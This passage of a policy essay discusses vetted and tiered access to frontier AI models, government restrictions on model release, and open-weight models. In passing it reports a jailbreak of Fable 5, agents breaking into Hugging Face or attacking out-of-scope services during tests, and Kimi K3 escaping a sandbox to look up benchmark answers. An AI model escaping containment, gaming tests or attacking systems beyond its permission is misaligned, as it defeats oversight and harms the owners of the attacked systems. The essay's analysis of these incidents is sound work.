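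Employees always have a model before the public does, if only because testing takes time. They are also few in number and known to the company, so the risk of misuse is smaller. But limiting access to employees only addresses the risk from malicious users. A model that may disobey instructions or break out of its sandbox is risky to use internally too. OpenAI accepted this in August when it paused work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules.

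The gap between the company's models and the public's can last even if every stage is temporary. If a company finishes a new model every two months and holds each one back for two months, the public will always be one model behind. If the company also uses its newest model to build the next one, outsiders will see the effects of faster research before they see the model that caused it, and governments will have less time to respond.

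Publishing results can partly make up for this. Anthropic released a 244-page description of Mythos Preview, the first it had published for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The UK AI Security Institute also independently tested the model. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal about what was coming, but they had to take most of it on trust.

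In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to believe it while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos leads in finding the most sophisticated ones and in exploiting flaws. The Institute's tests support the claim about exploiting flaws, since no earlier model had completed the attack on its simulated network, but they don't show which model finds the most flaws.

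There are good reasons to keep an unpatched flaw secret, so in April Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its reports, which partly prove its claims without revealing the flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. When Anthropic publishes a report after the patch, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had already written the report in April. Until then, the hash doesn't show how serious the flaw is. Quartz (2026) reports that the company also relaxed its rules so that partners could share their findings with regulators, maintainers and the public.

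People without access to the strongest model may also not realize they are getting a weaker one. At launch, Fable 5 gave some users worse help with machine-learning research without telling them. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic quickly changed the policy to tell users. The complaint was justified, because a researcher who doesn't know about the restriction may conclude that the model is bad at the task and publish that as a finding.

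Organisations that get early access gain a commercial advantage as well as better security. Glasswing's first partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and several of them sell security products or cloud services to firms that were left out. HaystackID, which sells data and legal services, suggested that insurers might start charging more to organisations outside the programme. That is speculation, but a bank with access to Mythos could reasonably tell customers that it was safer than a bank without it.

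Anthropic's best reply is that these companies maintain software that billions of people use, so a repair at Microsoft or Apple protects far more people than one at a small firm. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted the need for restriction when the project began (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). But Anthropic's reply supports early access only for work on widely used software, and it weakens with time. In June, when about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

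Staged release also lets a private company decide whose systems get repaired first, a power that usually belongs to governments. Anthropic consulted the US government about the expansion and suggested that an independent body might eventually run the work. Until one does, a water company in a country that Anthropic hasn't reached has nobody to appeal to. Shortening the stage reduces this problem but leaves less time for repairs.

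## Who gets fewer restrictions, and how are they vetted?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run programmes that give approved users help that their public products refuse. Unlike a staged release, which ends when everyone else gets the model, these programmes can continue for as long as ordinary users face restrictions. People who defend computer systems have been especially keen to join. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were getting frequent refusals from the leading models.

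### Why the request isn't enough

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to explain why restrictions on hacking also get in the way of honest work. A shopkeeper repairing a login page could make that request, and so could a thief with a copy of the page's code. A more capable monitor wouldn't solve the problem, because the two differ in whether they own the code and what they do next. Neither fact appears in the conversation, and the thief can claim to own the code.

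Some requests reveal intent, such as asking for help to steal a particular person's passwords, and a model can refuse those no matter who asks. Vetting is for the many requests where the work is legal only if the system's owner has given permission.

A developer can look for evidence about a user outside the conversation. Verifying the user's identity makes a ban harder to escape and helps the police find them. An employer has a reputation to protect and can notice an employee's misconduct. Monitors can compare a user's later behaviour with their stated purpose, so a hospital's security team that starts probing a foreign power company will stand out. These checks can't prove that someone is honest, but they can make it much more likely.

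### Matching access to the danger

In 2025 researchers proposed a strategy called differential access, which means shaping access to AI hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. They complained that developers usually asked how a capability could be misused without asking whether important defenders could safely use it. Their framework has three approaches:

- **Promote access**, for lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available, perhaps by publishing the weights, and may pay or help important defenders to adopt them.
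- **Manage access**, for medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks who users are, controls which features each of them gets, and gives some defenders priority.
- **Deny by default**, for the highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would give many people the attacking power of a nation state. Only a few thoroughly vetted defenders get them, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments.

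Under the framework, the approach shifts towards denying access to a capability as it becomes more powerful or more useful for attack than defence. It shifts back towards promoting access once open-weight models can do the same thing, because withholding the capability then mostly deprives defenders. Access also depends on how much society relies on a defender and whether that defender could keep a dangerous tool secure, so a big software supplier might get a capability that a small business can't.

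Schools and hospitals fit this scheme badly because they are frequent targets for criminals, but many have little security expertise. The framework suggests helping them indirectly, through safer tools or through companies that protect many customers. In its most restrictive example, one operator keeps a very capable model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences.

The framework doesn't set an exact boundary between medium and high risk, so a developer can use it to justify quite different decisions. It is more useful as a reminder that refusing everyone also has downsides.

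### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It offered defensive teams $10 million in free use and took expressions of interest in an invitation-only programme with more permissive models. In April it gave professionals who applied access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, its first model of the year made specifically for security work. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* describes the next model, which OpenAI previewed in May and then released in full to verified defenders.

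In August OpenAI divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for teams that test systems by attacking them. OpenAI has since added newer models:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Reviewing code, modelling threats, patching | Confirming reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches | Authorised attacks that test a system, and controlled research into new flaws |
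| Models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, among others | The Blue models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Who can apply | No application needed | Adults, organisations and governments | Organisations only |
| Checks | Ordinary account rules and monitoring | Identity verification, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations; individuals also need hardware security keys | Identity verification, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations; GPT-6 Cyber also needs a verified security set-up |

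A legal attestation is a signed statement, for example that the user has permission to test a system. A hardware security key is a small device that a person needs to log in, so a stolen password isn't enough. Once a customer is approved, restrictions loosen only after an administrator enables the access, and users of OpenAI's coding app then have to switch it on. Customers can't resell the access or build it into a product for outsiders, although OpenAI has a separate partner programme for security vendors.

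### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to the same set of advanced hacking requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login check:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference in this test because it removes the monitors around the model but not the refusals OpenAI trained into it. The requests were also the kind of work OpenAI intends for Red, so the test is a poor guide to how much Blue helps someone analyse malware. For Red users, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less, partly because researchers had complained about GPT-5.5-Cyber.

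One request was for a Mac program that gets past the system's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A security tester might need such a program to show a client what a thief could take from an employee's laptop, but a thief would need the same program. At this level of access, preventing misuse depends largely on choosing the right users and monitoring them.

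GPT-5.6-Cyber was less likely to refuse requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol did better at finding flaws and writing reports about them, and on one of OpenAI's two exploit tests under standard conditions. OpenAI used the cyber model to find two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Google issued a fix. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* calls this a verified public benefit. Outsiders can't yet check most of the other finds, which include more than 400 flaws in an operating system that OpenAI hasn't named.

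OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company count the trustworthiness of users as a safeguard, so The Next Web isn't quite right to argue that the framework governs how capable a model may be but leaves open who may use it. This provision became important in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, rated it Critical for cybersecurity, and initially limited it to selected Red customers. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber only High.

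### Keeping an agent within its permission

An honest user can still cause harm if an agent attacks a system without permission. OpenAI's agents did this in July, when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as trained to stay within the limits researchers set.

To test this, OpenAI gave the model a difficult task and surrounded it with other services that were deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of them counted as a violation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber committed violations in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, and never when it also had safety instructions.

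That is a very large improvement, but even a rare fault matters when a team runs an agent constantly. At a 0.07% violation rate, a thousand independent runs without the instructions would have about a 50% chance of including at least one violation. Real work may involve fewer situations that invite violations than this test did, or different ones that OpenAI didn't think of.

The result is about agents that disobey their users, and doesn't show that the model is safe with a dishonest user. A criminal who lies about having permission to test a bank will want the agent to stay within the scope they set, because that scope is the bank.

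### Why biology programmes want an institution

OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak Blue, but its biology programmes are for organisations and laboratories. One reason may be that a computer network's owner can agree to an attack on it, while nobody can agree to an outbreak on behalf of everyone it could affect. Institutions also often have biosafety staff and rules that a developer can build on.

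OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets the terms for using its general models with fewer obstacles. Applicants must prove who they are, where they work and that they have authority to apply. Their research must fit the institution's mission. The institution must attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest staff, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse or unauthorised access.

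A separate programme covers GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of biology models. OpenAI limited the first version to qualified companies in the United States in April, then opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Applicants need a beneficial purpose, good safety oversight and secure control over who uses the model.

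According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the GPT-Rosalind model family now has two access tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. Research is for more advanced biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. An organisation with Discovery access must pass another review to get Research access. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a further OpenAI scheme, for people building defences against biological threats.

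These checks seem stricter than those for Daybreak Blue, and the reasons for caution are stronger, since a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software patch. But OpenAI admits in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Anthropic's biology programme was less developed in August. Anthropic said then that its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug development, and that it was working with the US government to set up access for life scientists. It had enrolled the first participants. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that Anthropic had loosened its biology filter after consulting experts, but Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

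### Anthropic's three tiers and Google's partners

Anthropic has three tiers of access for cybersecurity, and its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out unusually detailed entry requirements. The Defense Access tier covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals with a paid account can apply. They must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

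Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and allows each up to 75 approved users. They need background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of their work. Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing move into this top tier. Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, are forbidden at every level.

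Google appears to rely more on choosing partners itself. Its Fairwind programme prioritises defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) reserved its security model Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners. Google hadn't published its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

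Publishing the criteria helps honest applicants prepare and lets outsiders judge whether the rules are fair, but it also lets dishonest applicants learn which documents to forge. On balance, Anthropic's approach seems better because its strongest requirements, such as membership of an established professional body, are hard to fake even by someone who knows them.

Outside evaluators need looser access too, because they have to find out what a model can do if its safeguards fail. The UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio had such access when they tested OpenAI's Astra models. The developer has a conflict of interest because it chooses who will judge its product. It could favour lenient evaluators or stop inviting those who embarrass it.

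### Fewer attackers or a smaller share of them

Any programme with limited places will contain fewer malicious people than the general public. That alone doesn't make vetting worthwhile, because the programme will also contain fewer people doing useful work.

Suppose that 100,000 people want advanced hacking help and 100 of them are malicious. On average, each honest user prevents one unit of damage and each malicious user causes 2,000. These figures are invented. The developer could admit everyone, admit a tenth of the applicants by lottery, or use a vetting process that admits half of the honest applicants and a tenth of the malicious ones:

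| | Honest users | Malicious users | Malicious share | Damage prevented minus damage caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% | −100,100 |
| Lottery | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% | −10,010 |
| Vetting | 49,950 | 10 | 0.02% | +29,950 |

The lottery and the vetting admit the same number of malicious people, but only the vetting does more good than harm. The lottery reduces the benefits and the damage by the same proportion, so the damage still outweighs the benefits however few people it admits. With these figures, access is worth giving only if an honest applicant is more than about twice as likely to get in as a malicious one.

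How well vetting works also depends on how many malicious people apply. If 300 applied instead of 100, the same process would admit 30 of them, and the result would be a loss of 10,050. Criminals have good reason to seek out the least restricted model, so a process that works for a small pilot might fail once the programme is well known.

### How a bad user gets through

A criminal can avoid applying for access by stealing an approved account. Hardware keys make this much harder, and Riley reports that software using GPT-6 Cyber must connect from approved networks by default. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their software's login codes at least every seven days, and is phasing out long-lasting codes in Defense Access from 15 December. But criminals who take control of an approved user's computer may be able to use the model after the user has logged in.

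A dishonest employee is harder to catch, because their identity, employer and job are all real. Limiting the number of users and making a named person responsible for them both help. Monitoring helps less than usual, because a tester's normal work looks like an attack. The most useful clue is probably which system the tester targets. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems an agent may access and to enforce those limits with its permission settings. But the customer chooses those systems, so an insider with enough authority could add a victim's.

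The developer can also misjudge an applicant. For Red Team Access, Anthropic will consider a small testing firm without established credentials if it has:

- been registered for at least a year
- published information about its services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a recent contract, test report or client reference

This would put off most opportunists, but a government or a well-organised criminal group could buy a small firm that already qualifies, or set one up and wait. The certificates show that people know how to break into systems but don't show that they are honest. Organisations also attest to some of their own security controls, and a false statement is a much bigger risk for a bank than for a front company that expects to disappear.

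Developers can limit harm by continuing to monitor users after approving them. Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it retain their data, and it can withdraw their access at any time. It exempts some organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep, which makes misuse of their accounts harder to trace.

### Honest people who can't get in

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets independent researchers apply for the tiers that allow offensive testing, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. A freelancer may do the same work as a security firm's employee and have a longer record of finding flaws. Riley reported in November that OpenAI was extending early access to Astra through Blue to individual researchers, but individuals approved for Blue now get fewer refusals on Astra only if they work within an organisation approved for Red.

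There is a reasonable argument for denying lightly restricted access to individuals. An organisation can supervise its staff, and a developer can hold it responsible for what they do, whereas a one-person company has nobody else to do the supervising. But this rule excludes people who work alone whatever their record. A developer could instead ask established researchers to vouch for them, or give them a test system to attack so that they don't need permission to attack a real one.

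Small organisations have to meet requirements that large ones often met years ago, such as formal security certificates and managed devices. Delays also hurt them more. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks but was taking longer because of high demand, and a small firm could lose the contract it needed the model for while waiting.

People in some countries can't get access, however good their evidence is. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists reasons for exclusion that include the local legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the technology or force an organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI's route to GPT-Rosalind for academic labs without an institutional agreement is open only to US universities.

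An honest company may have no choice if its government demands access to its account, which is a serious reason to restrict access by country. But blocking a whole country is a crude way to deal with that risk. If the block excludes honest and malicious applicants in equal proportion, the remaining users are no more trustworthy than if they had been chosen by lottery. The block also excludes hospitals that may face the same criminals as a hospital in London.

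Some people can benefit without passing the checks themselves. Anthropic lets approved security firms apply to use Claude on a customer's behalf, as long as their staff review the results and the customer never operates the model. OpenAI lets companies including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into their security products, according to The Next Web. A small clinic could get good protection this way if it can afford the service. These arrangements wouldn't help an independent researcher who wants to find flaws those companies miss.

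## When do governments decide who may use a model?

Companies usually choose their own users, but in June 2026 the US government intervened twice. Ten days before the first intervention, President Trump had signed an order setting up a government review of new models that was meant to be voluntary. The government then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, and later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of organisations. Anthropic's Fable 5 became available again after nineteen days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public after thirteen.

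### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a review with three parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking abilities.
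2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

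Other parts of the order are meant to widen access by directing agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which could help with backlogs like the one Project Glasswing created.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, points out several weaknesses in a voluntary review. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Government systems would also become a target because they would hold a lot of sensitive information about the models. The test for whether a model qualifies for review covers only hacking,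 so it would miss a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government directed it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

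The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce it. If that is right, turning off Fable 5 barely hindered an attacker who wanted this particular help.

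On 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

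The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. The classifier wrongly flags ordinary coding and debugging more often, so the settlement also inconveniences harmless users. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

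### The approved customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the models to about 20 organisations, which it didn't name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", while Fortune (2026) calls them customers the government had approved. Without published criteria, it is hard to know whether officials chose the customers or were only told who they were.

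OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners in other countries. The company accepted the limit as the quickest route to a general release while the government was still designing its review.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, then examined the models. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the public release, which took place on 9 July. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

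The official's description may be legally accurate. But OpenAI received the request two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's model off the market, and any sensible company would have taken that into account. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether OpenAI would have agreed without that example.

### Why an export rule can reach a chat window

Export controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". A company might therefore need a licence to show certain designs to an Indian engineer in its California office.

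The June directive applied this idea to AI models. According to Tech Policy Press, it treats access to a model's abilities much like access to controlled technical knowledge. The government's letter allowing Mythos 5 to return removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the directive as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

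People using a hosted model receive its outputs but not the model itself. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, each output is plainly released to a user. However, the letter required a licence for the two models themselves and didn't specify which of their outputs were controlled. The government might have meant to control outputs that users could obtain in future, but the bureau that runs the export rules has said that potential access isn't a release.

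The essay also discusses another route, in which the Commerce Department would have classified the models themselves under its list of controlled items. Lawyers still disagree about whether the existing rules support what the department did. If ordinary use of a hosted model counts as an export, the government can control access to almost any American model, not just Anthropic's, without a new law.

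Nationality is a crude test of who is dangerous, just as country blocks are in vetted-access programmes. The test makes more sense if the main worry is foreign intelligence services, but those services can recruit Americans or route their requests through American companies.

### Was the directive justified?

Officials worried that people could get around the safeguards on a model that was very capable at hacking. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best argument for suspending access. If a jailbreak might put dangerous abilities in foreign hands, the cautious response is to stop access before settling the technical dispute, because a suspension can end in a few weeks, while the damage from a major cyberattack may be permanent.

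This is a good reason for a government to have an emergency power, but on the public evidence it is a weaker defence of how the power was used here. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw and ran the comparison with other models itself. But outsiders could also test the models it used, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government may have had classified evidence to the contrary, but it hasn't published any.

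The treatment of GPT-5.6 also looks inconsistent. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in that model, a more serious kind of failure than the one in the Amazon report, yet the US government didn't oppose its public release in July. OpenAI may have fixed enough of the jailbreaks, and officials may have become more comfortable with imperfect safeguards after examining Fable 5. Anthropic had argued in June that treating a narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would halt new releases across the industry.

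Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would rate how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon method would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is correct. Such a scale would give officials a better basis for deciding whether to act than the mere existence of a jailbreak, but governments would be unwise to let a company score jailbreaks of its own model.

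### Is the voluntary review really a licensing system?

Critics with very different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had created an involuntary system of preapproval in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article by Adam Conner, argued that the government influences what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets it, and that it has shown what it can do to a company that resists. Conner made the same charge in the title of an October article for the legal publication Lawfare.

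Neither the June article nor Conner's August one claims that governments should never restrict a model. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but worries about unchecked discretion. An administration could secretly designate only one political party a trusted partner, or approve one company's model while delaying its competitor's. These examples are hypothetical, but the government was already in court with Anthropic over a separate attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so concern about favouritism isn't far-fetched.

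The administration finished the framework for the review around 1 August and declined to publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the campaign group Protect Democracy filed a month later to obtain the framework and to learn which companies are participating and what legal authority it rests on. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) shows that the secrecy continued into November.

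The public therefore has the text of the June order but not the rules for carrying it out. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to do badly on it. But De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that governments have long published the thresholds for controlling encryption and computer hardware while keeping their assessment methods classified. A company could see whether its product was covered without learning how officials would examine it.

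De Mooy also wants published criteria for early access, written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal and a time limit on reviews. If a review ran past the limit, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. This would occasionally force officials to decide before they were ready, but it would also prevent them from blocking a model indefinitely by never finishing the review. It would also help the hospitals and banks that lost Fable 5 without warning in June.

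### What the EU, California and New York require

Other governments have written public rules for the most capable models. The main ones are the safety chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who don't sign have to show that they comply by other means.

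| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of a similar size |
| Safeguards against misuse | Reduce severe risks to a level the developer can justify as acceptable | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
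| At release | Give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards | Publish a report on the model | Publish a report on the model |
| After a serious incident | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Who may use the model | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer decides |

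None of the three lists approved users. The EU code comes closest to addressing access, because its suggested safeguards include limiting a model to vetted users at first and widening access as evidence comes in. A signatory can choose other safeguards if they reduce the risk enough. If it can't get the risk down to an acceptable level, it has committed not to release the model.

SB 53 requires less of a developer, which has to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. California can fine the developer for breaking its own published rules or making false statements about them. But the law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards, so a company could comply by following a weak framework. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and is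 much closer to California's law.

The European Commission can go further than either state. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, and fine one that refuses. Unlike the June directive, the Act is a published law that sets out when the Commission can use this power. The Commission can decide whether Europeans get a model at all, but its officials don't choose individual customers.

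Whether the laws cover a model also depends partly on how much computing went into training it. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, while SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, ten times as many. Developers can work out in advance whether a model will cross these thresholds, but they can't predict the result of a classified test. However, De Mooy notes that better algorithms and additional training that uses little computing can make a model more dangerous without taking it over the threshold. The NSA's tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, though their secrecy makes them harder to trust.

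State laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in June that would have created federal rules and temporarily overridden some state AI laws.

### Amodei's proposals and the worry about incumbents

Since the directive, Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. It would also let governments block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

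The wait would restrict the developer's own use of its model, which limits on customers do not affect. It would also give outsiders some time to examine a model before work on its successor was well under way.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The concern is reasonable because large companies can absorb costs that small ones can't. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but 50% for one earning $100 million.

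A revenue threshold like California's would spare most small developers. The waiting period would also hurt the leading companies most, because they would have to pause while developers the law didn't cover kept going. So the objection seems stronger against expensive testing rules with a low threshold than against the plan as a whole. Incumbents could still benefit in less obvious ways, for instance if their own staff wrote the tests or had the best contacts among the officials who ran them.

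### Restricting a finding instead of a model

In December 2026, the restrictions applied to something models had discovered rather than to the models themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The New York Times reported that the NSA then asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

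In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Withholding a finding is much less intrusive than withdrawing a model, because everyone can keep using the model for other work. It also resembles how security researchers normally treat an unpatched flaw. But a model that found a weakness once may be able to find it again for someone else, so keeping the first answer secret does little unless the model also refuses to reproduce it. This is presumably why the companies also added safeguards.

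Those safeguards could hinder the people who design replacements for weak cryptography, since they need to know which attacks work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Secrecy is useful until the vulnerable systems are replaced, provided nobody else finds the same weaknesses first.

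## Do restrictions help when similar models can be downloaded?

Less than five months after Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) published the weights of GLM-5.3, which built software exploits almost as well. Anyone with a copy can use it without being vetted by Anthropic. Restrictions on closed models can still be useful, but mainly for abilities that open-weight models don't have yet.

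### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Monitoring, account bans and withdrawing the model all stop working once people run copies on their own machines, because their requests never reach the developer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that companies hosting open-weight models could still help with some monitoring, but attackers with their own hardware can avoid those companies.

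Developers can't correct faults in published copies either. In August 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped from a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could train a better successor but couldn't change the copies people had already downloaded.

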